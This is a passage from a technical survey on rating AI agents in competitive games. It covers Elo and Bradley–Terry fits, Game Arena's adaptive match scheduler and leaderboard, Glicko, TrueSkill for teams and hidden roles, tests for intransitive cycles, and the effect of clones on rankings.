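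$$\frac{174}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

After 400 matches between two equally skilled agents, the 95% interval for the difference in their Elo ratings is about ±34 points. If one agent instead wins 95% of the matches, the interval is ±78 points, because most of the results only confirm what the evaluator already expected.

Game Arena fixes the average rating of a group of models. Its first release covered 23 models and set the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to zero. Sonnet then gained 95 points from an updated harness, and GPT-6 Luna became the weakest. If the weakest model had still defined zero, GPT-5.4's rating would have fallen from 220 to 130 even though the model had not changed. Plomecka and colleagues instead kept the average of the 15 unchanged models at its old value, 165.49.

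### Game Arena's leaderboard

By November 2026, Game Arena had rated 39 models in ten games from 147,015 matches. That is 61.7% fewer matches than if every scheduled pair had played up to its match limit, because an adaptive scheduler chose which pairs played next.

The scheduler works on each game separately. Every four minutes or so it fits a Bradley–Terry model to the finished matches. For each pair it takes the gap *d* between the two fitted strengths and the variance *V* of that gap, and computes its confidence that it has the two models in the right order:

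$$q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|d|}{\sqrt{V}}\right)$$

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. A pair that has never played has *q* = 0.5. Up to *q* = 0.95 the pair keeps its full target of matches, and above that it keeps a fraction

$$1 - \left(\frac{q - 0.95}{0.05}\right)^3$$

With a target of 100 matches, the pair still gets 78 at *q* = 0.98 and 48 at *q* = 0.99. If later results lower the confidence, the target rises again. Pairs within 40 points used 96% of their limit, and pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%. The model calls cost $1.44 million, $2.37 million less than playing every pair to its limit would have cost.

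The true saving is a little smaller than 61.7%. In the two team games, the scheduler counted each match as four results, so it underestimated the uncertainty and stopped too soon. If it had played both team games to their limits, the total saving would have been 53%. The saving was 61.9% in the other eight games, which did not have this error.

The best check on the scheduler's accuracy is the 18-model chess tournament, where an even spread of 24% of the games had recovered the top five only about half the time. Plomecka and colleagues replayed the tournament 200 times with the scheduler choosing the same number of games, and it found the same top five every time. Its ratings were no closer to those of the full tournament, with a typical error of 36 points compared with 34 for the even spread. The scheduler chooses matches that settle the order, so it doesn't help a user who needs an accurate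 gap between a strong model and a weak one.

Some games supply far more matches than others. Poker produced 29,932 and chess 8,838, so a simple fit would give poker more than three times as much influence. The leaderboard weights each match in game *g* by $1/N_g$, where $N_g$ is the number of matches in that game, and fits one strength per model to everything together:

$$\ell(\gamma) = \sum_g \frac{1}{N_g} \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}^{(g)} \log \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

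To get the intervals, Plomecka and colleagues drew 500 random resamples of the matches, with replacement, and refitted the model to each.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 | 416.2 to 431.6 | 3,739 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 | 354.3 to 368.1 | 5,488 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356.1 | 348.6 to 363.5 | 4,759 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313.3 | 306.1 to 320.8 | 6,125 |
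| GPT-5.5 | 283.6 | 276.5 to 290.1 | 7,410 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278.4 | 271.6 to 285.2 | 5,823 |
| GPT-6 Luna (last) | 77.8 | 69.4 to 86.0 | 5,318 |

With a 63-point lead, Carbon is expected to score 59% against Argon. The intervals of Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap, as do those of many neighbours lower down the list. The data were sufficient to separate only 11 of the 38 pairs of adjacent models.

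The leaderboard's 59% covers all ten games and doesn't describe any one of them. Going by their ratings in each game, Carbon should score 83% against Argon at chess but 3% at Dots and Boxes, where Carbon came last. Combining the games also makes the rating scale much narrower. A typical model is 235 points away from its opponent within a single game but only 92 on the combined scale.

The combined order is fairly robust to the method used to combine the ten games. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other methods, including averaging the models' ranks and giving every match equal weight. Each reversed the order of 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models, and five of the six kept the same top four. Leaving out any one game also kept the same top four. None of these checks covers poker for the top three models. The public poker data stopped in early October, so those models have no poker results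 and their ratings come from the other nine games.

Plomecka and colleagues warn that the ratings depend on the pool of models, the set of games, the rules for filtering matches and the matches actually played. Ratings shifted between the two releases even for models that hadn't changed. GPT-5.5 fell from 310.6 to 283.6 as 16 new models arrived and eight others got the new harness, and its two intervals don't overlap. GPT-5.4 mini rose by 19 points. The ranking of the unchanged models was much more stable, with only two of their 105 pairs switching places.

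One strength per model does not describe all ten games correctly, so a model's rating depends partly on how many of its matches are close contests. If it did, new opponents would make the ratings more precise without moving them systematically. Plomecka and colleagues showed this dependence by removing each model from the record and simulating its return. The simulated scheduler stopped nearly all the most lopsided pairings after two matches, whereas the real one had played about seven. The three top models therefore played more of their matches against close rivals, and their ratings fell by 61 to 71 points. That shift is about four times the width of their published intervals, which cover only the luck in the matches.

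The leaderboard's broad order is more reliable than a model's exact rating. A 20-point gain between two releases is weak evidence of improvement unless both ratings came from the same pool and a similar schedule.

### What wins and losses leave out

Bradley–Terry and Elo use only who won, so an agent that wins by one chip gets the same credit as one that wins by a thousand. Suppose a poker agent wins 60% of its matches by 10 chips and loses the other 40% by 50. Its rating will be 70 points higher than its opponent's, even though it loses 14 chips per match on average and the opponent is the better choice for whoever pays the losses.

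If margins of victory follow a bell curve and two agents are closely matched, an evaluator who records only the winner needs about 57% more matches to detect which agent is better than one who records the margin. Recording only the winner can take fewer matches in games like no-limit poker, where a few huge pots dominate the total, because it limits the influence of any single pot.

The loss of information is more serious in general-sum games. In Game Arena's bargaining game, two models divide books, hats and basketballs, and each places its own private value on the items. Both get zero if they fail to agree. The leaderboard reduces each match to a win, a draw or a loss. If the win went to whoever got more points, an agent that accepted 7 points while its counterparty got 8 would lose. An agent that walked away from every deal would draw every match, so its rating would match its opponents'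 even though it earned nothing.

A draw in a bargaining game can mean an equal split or a breakdown. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol bargained in Game Arena, 12 of their 22 matches ended in draws, and the win–draw–loss record doesn't show which were equal splits and which were breakdowns. To measure how much value an agent creates, an evaluator needs its average payoffs, which ratings can at most supplement.

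### Comparing Elo with other ranking methods

Averaging payoffs also has a weakness when they come from games with different scales. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly 17 methods, including plain averaging and Elo, rank eight agents correctly. In each of 10,000 rounds, a method chooses a task and two agents, receives both scores and updates its ranking. The agents don't play each other, so Elo counts the one with the higher score on the task as the winner.

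Lanctot and colleagues ran one experiment on artificial data with a true ranking, and the 50 tasks deviated from that ranking a little or a lot. Another experiment used published results for eight players of 57 Atari games, including a person and a program that moves at random. The error below is averaged over all the rounds and runs from 0 for a perfect ranking to 1. It depends mostly on how many of the true top three a method misses, and partly on their order.

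| Method | Artificial data, similar tasks | Artificial data, varied tasks | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the scores | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo, refitted to all results | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |

Averaging did slightly better than Elo on the artificial data, where every task's scores came from the same range. On Atari, averaging's error was about seven times Elo's, even though Lanctot and colleagues had rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 100. Updating Elo ratings after each match did only a little worse on Atari than refitting them, with an error of 0.037.

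Soft Condorcet Optimization also gives each agent a rating, but chooses the ratings to minimise a smoothed count of the pairwise comparisons that the ranking gets wrong. If one agent beats every other in a majority of comparisons, the method's best solution ranks that agent first. The method had the lowest error on Atari, but the test may favour it. The Atari players' true ranking is unknown, so Lanctot and colleagues measured error against the ranking that disagrees least with the 57 games' separate rankings, which is close to what the method optimises.

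Overall, they conclude that Elo is consistently reliable despite its known theoretical flaws. The agents only did the same tasks side by side, so the result supports using Elo to rank agents from noisy comparisons. The experiments didn't test Elo on agents that respond to each other, where an agent's strength can depend on its opponent.

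## Glicko and TrueSkill for uncertain skill, teams and many players

An Elo rating is a single number with no measure of its uncertainty. An agent that has played three matches and one that has played 3,000 can both be rated 1,500, and online Elo will move both ratings by the same amount after they meet. The formula also needs exactly two sides, while many tests of language models have three to eight players, sometimes in teams. Glicko adds a measure of uncertainty to each rating, and TrueSkill extends this to teams and to games with any number of sides.

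### Glicko's rating deviation

The statistician Mark Glickman invented Glicko in the mid-1990s. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (2000), he says Elo's fundamental weakness is that it treats all ratings as equally precise. Glicko gives each player a rating *r* and a rating deviation (RD), the standard deviation of the uncertainty about *r*. An agent rated 1,500 with an RD of 50 probably has a true rating between 1,400 and 1,600.

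Glickman's *Glicko-Boost* gives the update after a set of matches as

$$RD' = \left(\frac{1}{RD^2} + q^2\sum_j g_j^2 E_j(1-E_j)\right)^{-1/2} \qquad r' = r + q\,RD'^2 \sum_j g_j\,(s_j - E_j)$$

Here $s_j$ is the result against opponent *j*, $E_j$ is the expected score, and *q* is (ln 10)/400. The factor $g_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the opponent's RD grows, so a win over a player of uncertain strength counts for less.

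Suppose a new agent with a rating of 1,500 and an RD of 350 beats an established agent with the same rating and an RD of 50. The new agent's rating rises by 175 points and its RD falls to 248. The established agent loses only 5 points. Elo with *K* = 32 would have changed each rating by 16 points.

Between rating periods the RD grows again, up to a cap of 350, because a person who hasn't played for a while may have improved or got rusty. Glicko-2 also changes the rating more when a player's results suddenly stop matching it. Neither feature is useful for rating a fixed AI agent.

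### How TrueSkill models a match

Herbrich, Minka and Graepel's *TrueSkill* describes the system Microsoft built to match players on Xbox Live, its online gaming service. The model has four parts.

The belief about each player's skill *s* is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. In any one match the player's performance *p* varies around that skill with standard deviation *β*. A team's performance *t* is the sum of its members' performances. The teams then finish in the order of their performances:

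$$s_i \sim N(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2) \qquad p_i \sim N(s_i, \beta^2) \qquad t_j = \sum_{i \in j} p_i \qquad t_{1st} > t_{2nd} > t_{3rd} > \dots$$

In TrueSkill, every player starts with *μ* = 25 and *σ* = 25/3, and *β*, which sets the scale, is 25/6. If the evaluator knows both skills exactly, a player who is one *β* (4.17 points) ahead wins 76% of matches, which corresponds to a 200-point Elo gap.

Two sides draw when their performances differ by less than a margin *ε*. The evaluator sets the margin from the share of matches between equal sides that end in a draw:

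$$P(\text{draw}) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta\sqrt{n_1+n_2}}\right) - 1$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of players on the two sides and *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. If a tenth of one-on-one matches end in a draw, *ε* is 0.74.

### One match between two newcomers

Suppose A beats B in a game without draws. The update first combines all the uncertainty about the match into one figure, *c*, and measures A's lead in those units:

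$$c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 \qquad t = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{c}$$

With the default values, *c* is 13.18 and *t* is 0, because both means are 25. Two correction factors follow, with *φ* for the height of the normal curve:

$$v = \frac{\varphi(t)}{\Phi(t)} \qquad w = v\,(v+t)$$

The factor *v* is larger when the result is more surprising. Here *v* is 0.798 and *w* is 0.637. The winner's mean rises by $\sigma_A^2 v/c$ and the loser's falls by $\sigma_B^2 v/c$, both 4.2 points in this case. The update also multiplies each player's variance by $1 - \sigma^2 w/c^2$. A's mean is now 29.2 and B's is 20.8, each with a standard deviation of 7.19.

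Xbox Live ranked players by *μ* − 3*σ*. Under the model, a player's true skill exceeds this conservative figure with more than 99% probability. A newcomer starts at 25 − 3 × 25/3 = 0. The table shows the ratings of A and B through a second match, which A also wins.

| | A: mean ± deviation | A: conservative rank | B: mean ± deviation | B: conservative rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 25.0 ± 8.33 | 0.00 | 25.0 ± 8.33 | 0.00 |
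| After A's first win | 29.2 ± 7.19 | 7.62 | 20.8 ± 7.19 | −0.79 |
| After A's second win | 31.0 ± 6.56 | 11.32 | 19.0 ± 6.56 | −0.65 |

B's conservative rank, *μ* − 3*σ*, went up after a second defeat. The loss was not very surprising, so B's mean *μ* fell by only 1.8 points, while its deviation *σ* shrank by enough to outweigh that. Ranking this way keeps lucky newcomers off the top of a leaderboard, but it also rewards agents for playing more, so an evaluator who uses it should give every agent a similar number of matches.

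### Three or more sides

When A, B and C finish in that order, TrueSkill breaks the result into two comparisons between neighbours, A over B and B over C, which together imply A over C. Both comparisons involve B, so the calculation can't settle either one separately and has to alternate between them.

TrueSkill first uses its current beliefs to compute a normal distribution for each side's performance, then the distribution of the difference between A and B. Since A won, the difference must be positive, so the calculation cuts off the negative part of the curve. It replaces the lopsided remainder with the normal curve that has the same mean and variance, which lowers the estimate of how well B played. The calculation uses this lower estimate to compare B with C, where B's win raises it again, and then returns to A and B with the new estimate. It repeats these steps until the numbers stop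 changing, then uses the results to update its beliefs about the players' skills. This procedure is called message passing because each step passes a mean and a variance to the next instead of the whole distribution.

After a match between three newcomers, their mean skills are about 31.3, 25.0 and 18.7. The winner gains more than it would by beating one opponent because it beat two. B, which finished second, keeps the same mean, but its deviation falls the most, to about 6.2, because it lost to one player and beat the other.

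Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of matches from the test version of the video game Halo 2. For matches with more than two players, they calculated each player's Elo update by averaging the updates against each of the other players. They also tested each system on the 20% of matches that the other system predicted would be closest. They measured error as the percentage of teams that each system placed in the wrong order.

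| Type of match | Elo, all matches | TrueSkill, all matches | Elo, on TrueSkill's close matches | TrueSkill, on Elo's close matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight players, no teams | 32.14 | 30.82 | 38.30 | 35.64 |
| One against one | 33.24 | 32.44 | 40.57 | 30.83 |
| Four against four | 34.92 | 35.23 | 42.55 | 37.17 |
| Eight against eight | 39.49 | 38.15 | 44.12 | 29.94 |

Over all matches, TrueSkill's prediction error was at most 1.3 percentage points lower than Elo's, and with teams of four it was slightly higher. TrueSkill was much better at finding even contests, since the matches it picked as most even had higher prediction errors. This matters to an evaluator who wants to run matches where the outcome is least certain.

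### Agents that don't change

TrueSkill widens every player's deviation slightly before each match because, with its first human testers, some ratings got stuck at low values even after the players had practised and improved a lot (Winn, *Allowing the skills to vary*).

For a fixed AI agent, the widening only adds noise. With the default setting and evenly matched opponents, the deviation settles at about 0.8 no matter how many matches the agent plays, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±70 Elo points. Evaluators of fixed agents should set the widening to zero.

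Like online Elo ratings, TrueSkill ratings depend on the order of results. If two newcomers play twice, and A wins the first match and B the second, an exact calculation would rate them equally, but TrueSkill puts B at 26.5 and A at 23.5. The first match links the estimates of their skills, because if A is weak then B is probably weaker still. TrueSkill drops that link because it keeps a separate mean and deviation for each player. Refitting the whole record, as with Bradley–Terry, avoids the problem.

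Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) chose TrueSkill for *TextArena*, their online collection of text games, which has 47 games for two players and 11 for more than two. They wanted one system that could handle teams, varying numbers of players and newcomers, and in their experiments it reached a reliable estimate faster than Elo. Each model starts at 25 with a standard deviation of 25/3, and its rating changes after every match. All human players share a single entry, "Humanity", so its rating describes whichever people chose to play.

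The competition in *MINDGAMES* ran on TextArena with the same starting values, in games for two to six players. Before the final stage, the organisers froze the entries and reset all ratings, so no team could carry over a lucky run from the open phase. They also required at least 50 games in Secret Mafia and 30 in each of the other three.

Crashes and illegal moves are a particular problem with AI agents. Half of the 882 Secret Mafia games in the final stage contained at least one error. Under Elo, a single match can't lower a player's rating by more than *K* points, so losing to a much weaker opponent lowers it at most twice as much as losing to an equal. TrueSkill has no such limit, and a loss to an opponent 20 points lower reduces the rating over four times as much as a loss to an equal, so one malformed move can undo many good results. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*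 (2021) suggests replacing the normal distribution of performances with one that limits the influence of such outliers. It also notes that nobody had proved that TrueSkill is incentive-aligned, meaning that a player can never gain by playing worse.

### Who gets the credit in a team

TrueSkill divides the credit for a team's result according to how uncertain each member's skill is. Suppose a newcomer with a deviation of 8.33 and a well-known agent with a deviation of 1 beat two well-known agents, and all four have a mean of 25. The newcomer gains 4.7 points and its partner gains 0.07. TrueSkill has no record of what each teammate contributed to the win, and the newcomer gains more because its skill was much less certain than its partner's.

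Individual skills can be estimated from team results only if partners change. If two agents always play together, we can estimate the sum of their skills from the results but not each agent's share. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained simulated footballers for two-a-side matches and drew the four players for each match at random from a population of 32. Each agent's Elo rating was therefore based on matches with many different team-mates.

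Changing partners doesn't help when a team's performance isn't the sum of its members' skills. Herbrich and colleagues suspected this was why TrueSkill also did a poor job of finding even matches between teams of four in Halo 2. Most of those matches were capture-the-flag, in which players take different jobs. Language models can combine badly for other reasons. Agent D from the earlier card-game example scored far higher with its own copy than with other partners, and no single skill value for D can produce both scores. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the rating model's predictions with the results of particular line-ups. If some pairs consistently do better or worse than predicted, the evaluator should report the line-ups separately.

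### Two against one

With three sides, the result also depends on whom the others choose to attack. In the MINDGAMES contest's three-player prisoner's dilemma, the players talk, and then each chooses whether to cooperate or defect with each opponent separately. The player or players with the highest total win.

Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a defector gets 5 from a cooperator, who gets 0. A and B agree to cooperate with each other and defect against C. If C defects against both, A and B each earn 4 per round and C earns 2. If C cooperates with both, it earns nothing, so C earns less than A and B however it plays, even if it is the most skilful of the three.

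TrueSkill assumes that performances are independent, so it would count the result as a poor performance by C. Over many games with random line-ups, this error averages out if every agent is equally likely to be the target. It doesn't average out if the players gang up on whoever has the strongest reputation, or favour their own kind, as the voters in Murphy's game did. Hiding the models' names from one another helps with both problems, although a model might still recognise another by its style. An agent that is good at persuading others to ally with it deserves credit for that, so the evaluator has to decide whether persuasion is part of the skill under test. *Game Arena* lists coalitions and fair credit within teams among its open problems.

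### Ratings for each role

In a hidden-role game, a few players secretly work against the rest. Game Arena's version of Werewolf has two werewolves, who try to eliminate the others, and six villagers, who try to find and vote out the werewolves. One villager, the Seer, can check one player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect somebody.

An evaluator can't simply enter these teams into TrueSkill. If all eight agents have a mean of 25, the village's total is 150 and the werewolves' is 50, so the model predicts a village win practically every time. But the village won only 56.7% of 500 games in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight seats. TrueSkill would treat a werewolf win as an enormous upset and change every rating too much.

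One solution is to add a bonus for the side, like the bonus for moving first. *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?* (2025) does this in a game of civilians against undercover players, where the civilians win two thirds of games between equally skilled agents. The bonus is the Elo gap that predicts a score of 2/3:

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{2/3}{1/3} \approx 120$$

With *K* = 32 and otherwise equal ratings, a civilian then gains 10.7 points for a win and loses 21.3 for a defeat, so the gains and losses cancel out if it wins two games in three. By contrast, *LLMsPark* (2025) uses plain Elo in a set of games that includes a six-player hidden-role game. Its formula has no term for the role, so an agent can gain points just by being assigned the favoured side more often.

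A bonus measured once can go out of date when the rules or the agents change. Under Game Arena's first set of rules, the village won 73.4% of games, because the Seer could reveal its identity immediately and the Doctor could protect it every night. The organisers reduced this to 56.7% by restricting the Doctor, cancelling eliminations after tied votes and rotating the order of speaking. In the MINDGAMES contest, one team raised its agent's win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as mafia stayed between 88% and 96%. A bonus fitted to the earlier agent would have been badly wrong for the later one.

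That example also shows why an agent may need a separate rating for each role, since lying as a werewolf and reasoning as a villager are different abilities. Game Arena's organisers played 31,472 games of Werewolf among eight models and estimated how much each model added to its side's chance of winning in each role. The estimated contributions were negative for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning as the Seer, and for GPT-5 mini in every role. Elo adapted for groups and OpenSkill, a system similar to TrueSkill, ranked the models similarly but with wider intervals, and had trouble separating the best ones.

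Rating each model separately in each role takes far more data, because eight models in four roles need 32 ratings instead of eight. If the seats were evenly shared, each model in Game Arena was the Seer in about 3,900 games. An agent that plays 50 six-player games in random roles will be the detective, a similar role, about eight times. With so few games, a shared bonus for each role is the better choice. *Rating system for asymmetric multiplayer games* (2015) uses this approach for an online board-game site, rating factions separately from the players who control them.

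An evaluator can also directly measure how well an agent plays a role, instead of inferring it from wins. *SocialGym* (2026) counts how often villagers vote for a living werewolf and compares this with random voting. GPT-5-mini voted for a werewolf 77% of the time, compared with 39% for random voting, and GPT-4o did so 76% of the time, compared with 41%. Every vote provides evidence, and a villager who reasons well gets credit even if the others vote badly. The rate still depends on how well the werewolves lie, so it can only be used to compare models that faced the same werewolves.

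### Using more than who won

The original TrueSkill uses only the final standings. *TrueSkill 2* (2018) adds information that shooting games already record, including a player's experience, whether team-mates joined as a squad, kills, tendency to quit and skill in other modes of the same game. On past matches in Halo 5, it predicted 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 52% for TrueSkill.

Some of these additions suit AI agents better than others. Crashes and illegal moves are the natural counterpart of quitting, and tracking their rate separately would keep them from distorting the estimate of how well an agent plays. Squad membership could represent agents that regularly play together. Skill in other games is a weaker guide. In *Game Arena*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at standard chess and at Werewolf but eighth of ten models at poker. Counting individual actions such as kills is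 risky if developers can tune agents for them, because an agent could then raise its rating without helping its team win.

Luck is a further reason to look beyond the winner. Chakraborty, Maitra and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Skill Ratings to Luck-Based Hidden-Information Games*, modify Elo for two-player Rummy, in which players try to arrange 13 cards into sets and runs. Each player's final score is the value of the cards left over, from 0 for a complete hand up to 80. The method takes the two final scores, adds them up and works out how the total should have split, given the players' ratings and the quality of their starting hands:

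$$B_1 = \frac{A_1 + A_2}{1 + 10^{-(\alpha D_R + \beta D_H)}} \qquad B_2 = A_1 + A_2 - B_1$$

$A_1$ and $A_2$ are the actual scores, $D_R$ is the difference in ratings, and $D_H$ is the difference between the scores of the two starting hands. Here *β* is a weight on the starting hands, unrelated to TrueSkill's *β*. Each player's rating rises by 0.625 points for every point they score above the benchmark *B* and falls by 0.625 for every point below it. If two equally rated players with equal hands finish on 0 and 30, each has a benchmark of 15, so the winner gains 9.4 rating points. If they finish on 0 and 60, the winner gains 18.8.

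Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on six scripted strategies, each of which played 45,000 games. The ratings settled after about 5,000 games and separated the strategies clearly. Plain Elo produced a similar order on the same games, but its ratings fluctuated a little more. For the four best strategies, they fluctuated by 4.6% to 4.8% of their average, compared with 3.2% to 3.4% for the new method. Fluctuations also depend on the step size, so this is weak evidence that the new method measures skill better.

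The correction for the starting hand is also doubtful. A higher starting score means a worse hand, so, as Chakraborty and colleagues argue, *β* must be positive to give the player with the worse hand an easier benchmark. But they fit and use a value of −0.0127. Unless the minus sign is a misprint, the formula gives the player with the worse hand a harder benchmark, which is the opposite of a correction for luck.

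Adjusting for luck should help most when matches are few, and least with 45,000 games per strategy. An evaluator who can run only a few hundred matches could first correct each result for chance, using the unbiased method from poker, and then fit the ratings to the corrected payoffs.

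## When a single ranking misleads

Ratings place all agents on one line. If A is above B and B is above C, the formula predicts that A will usually beat C. This prediction fails in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Results that contain such a cycle are called intransitive.

Real agents produce cycles too. In the AlphaGo results from Balduzzi and colleagues, one version usually beat a second, the second won every game against the Go program Zen, and Zen usually beat the first. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

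### How the schedule sets the ratings

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. In Elo, a 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of 147 points. If the evaluator schedules only A against B and B against C, Elo adds the two leads and puts A 294 points above C. That lead predicts that A will win 84% of its matches against C, but A wins only 30%.

Which agent leads depends on which pairing is left out. C leads without the B–C matches, and B leads without the A–B matches. The result also changes gradually as the missing A–C matches are added. The table assumes 100 matches each for A–B and B–C.

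| Matches between A and C | A's lead over C (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 294 |
| 10 | 218 |
| 25 | 143 |
| 50 | 70 |
| 100 | 0 |
| 200 | −56 |

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved that this problem is general. They define a player's final rating as the level at which Elo's expected change is zero. A fixed schedule that connects all the players has exactly one set of final ratings. But if the true win rates don't fit the Elo formula exactly, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings.

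The proof uses schedules in which only one chain of matches links any two players. The gap between their ratings then equals the sum of the leads along that chain. A's rating minus C's is −147 points when the schedule links them directly and +294 when it links them through B. Playing more matches on the same schedule makes the ratings more stable, but they still depend on the schedule. This helps explain why the ratings of Game Arena's top models fell when a simulated scheduler gave them a larger share of matches against close rivals.

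### Testing for cycles

An evaluator can start by comparing the win rate that the ratings predict for each pair with the one in the data. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of matches between *i* and *j*, $\hat p_{ij}$ the observed win rate and $p_{ij}$ the predicted one, the total misfit is

$$Q = \sum_{i<j} \frac{n_{ij}\,(\hat p_{ij} - p_{ij})^2}{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}$$

If the ratings are right, *Q* approximately follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of pairs that met, minus the number of agents, plus one. With 100 matches for each pair in the example, Elo rates the three agents equally and predicts 50% for every pair. Each pair contributes 100 × 0.2² / 0.25 = 16, so *Q* is 48 with one degree of freedom. If the ratings were right, *Q* would exceed 3.84 only one time in 20.

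If the only matches are A–B and B–C, the ratings fit both results perfectly, so the test has no degrees of freedom left and can't detect a misfit. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove the same for a similar test that uses margins of victory. Tests of this kind can detect a cycle only if the schedule contains closed loops of matches.

A large *Q* shows that the ratings fit badly, but it doesn't prove that there is a cycle. To look for one, the evaluator adds up the log-odds around each group of three agents:

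$$\ln\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}} + \ln\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}} + \ln\frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}}$$

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo can reproduce all the win rates exactly if and only if this sum is zero for every trio. In the example the sum is 3 × 0.847 = 2.54, with a standard error of 0.38 after 100 matches per pair. The sum can also differ from zero when A beats both B and C, so a cycle also requires each agent to beat the next one more than half the time. In the example each win rate is 70%, four standard errors above 50%.

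Sampling error produces many false cycles. If three agents are equally good, their results form a cycle by luck one time in four. A leaderboard with 39 equally good models has 9,139 trios and would show about 2,300 cycles. An evaluator who searches every trio should correct for the number of trios, or run one test on all the results together.

The overall test is also better at finding real cycles than the classic Kendall–Smith test, which counts them. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 competitors with ten matches per pair and built in two cyclic trios. Their test detected the cycles in 81.8% of simulations, compared with 7.8% for Kendall–Smith. When most pairs had few matches, their test found a planted cycle only 10.7% of the time. Restricting it to pairs with at least ten matches raised this to 67.8%.

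Singh and Davidov also applied the test to nine seasons of NBA basketball, and the results departed significantly from a single scale in every season. They then looked for loops in the raw win rates to identify the teams involved, and found 12 of the 30 teams in 2023–24. That list is much weaker evidence, because NBA teams meet only two to four times a season, so luck must create many of the loops.

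Failing to find a cycle doesn't show that none exists, since there may be too few matches to detect one. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) instead assumes a cycle exists until the data rule it out. The test measures how strongly the results contradict a cycle in each direction for every trio of agents, and takes the smallest of these values as its statistic. At the 5% level, the statistic must exceed 4.23 to rule out cycles, no matter how many agents there are.

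Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60 of 100 matches. Only the A–C result contradicts the cycle from A to B to C and back to A. Its contribution is 2 × 100 × (0.4 ln 0.8 + 0.6 ln 1.2) = 4.03, just below the threshold. With 106 matches per pair and the same win rates, the evaluator could rule out a cycle. The test requires an equal number of matches for every pair, so it doesn't suit a leaderboard with an adaptive schedule. It is also unlikely to rule out a cycle when two of the three pairings in some trio are nearly even, which is common among closely matched models.

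To measure how much a cycle matters, Hamilton and colleagues split the log-odds table into a part that ratings can explain and a cyclic remainder. They add 1 to the size of each part, then divide the cyclic figure by the other. A result above 1 means the cyclic part is larger, and the example with three 70% win rates scores 3.1. In their simulations, a precise estimate took more than 1,000 games per pair, but a rough one took far fewer. For Game Arena's 39 models, 1,000 games per pair would mean 741,000 matches, five times as many as it has played. Ratings can't fill in the missing pairs, because results predicted from ratings never contain cycles.

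### Wrong rankings without a cycle

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows that Elo can misrank agents even when there is no cycle. Suppose agent X beats both Y and Z 55% of the time, and Y beats Z 95% of the time. Although X is favored against both of the others, if all pairs play equally often, Elo rates Y about 77 points above X and predicts that Y will win 61% of their matches.

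In a balanced round robin, Elo ranks agents by their total wins. X wins 55% of its matches overall and Y wins 70%, because it does so well against Z. In this example, Y ranks above X whenever it beats Z more than 65% of the time. Whether this is an error depends on the purpose of the ranking. Y is the better choice for someone who will meet Y- and Z-like opponents equally often, but Elo wrongly favors Y over X in a match between the two.

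Bertrand and colleagues give each agent two scores, *u* and *v*, and predict

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i v_j - v_i u_j)}}$$

If every *v* is 1, the formula is Elo on a different scale. In a game without cycles, we can choose the scores so that every *v* is positive. The ratio *u*/*v* then determines the agents' ranking, and *v* determines how decisive an agent's matches are. X has a high ratio and a low *v*, so it wins narrowly against everyone. The formula can also represent a pure cycle.

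Balduzzi and colleagues instead keep the Elo rating and add a short list of numbers per agent to describe the cycles. With two extra numbers, their method picked the right favourite in all three Go pairings. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) similarly assumes that a few hidden traits explain most of the table of win rates. These models improve predictions for particular matches, but they need more data than Elo and don't show which agent in a cycle is best.

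### Clones

Clones are copies or near-copies of an agent already in the pool. They are common in AI tests because developers often enter several versions of one model, or the same model with slightly different prompts.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In a pool with one copy of each, every move averages 0. If two more copies of scissors join the pool, rock averages +0.4 over the five entries, scissors 0 and paper −0.4.

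| Move | Against rock | Against paper | Against three scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +3 | +0.4 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −3 | −0.4 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

If rock, paper and scissors each play the others once, they tie. Adding a second scissors player puts rock in the lead, although nothing about rock has changed. A developer could raise an agent's score in the same way, by entering copies of an agent that it beats.

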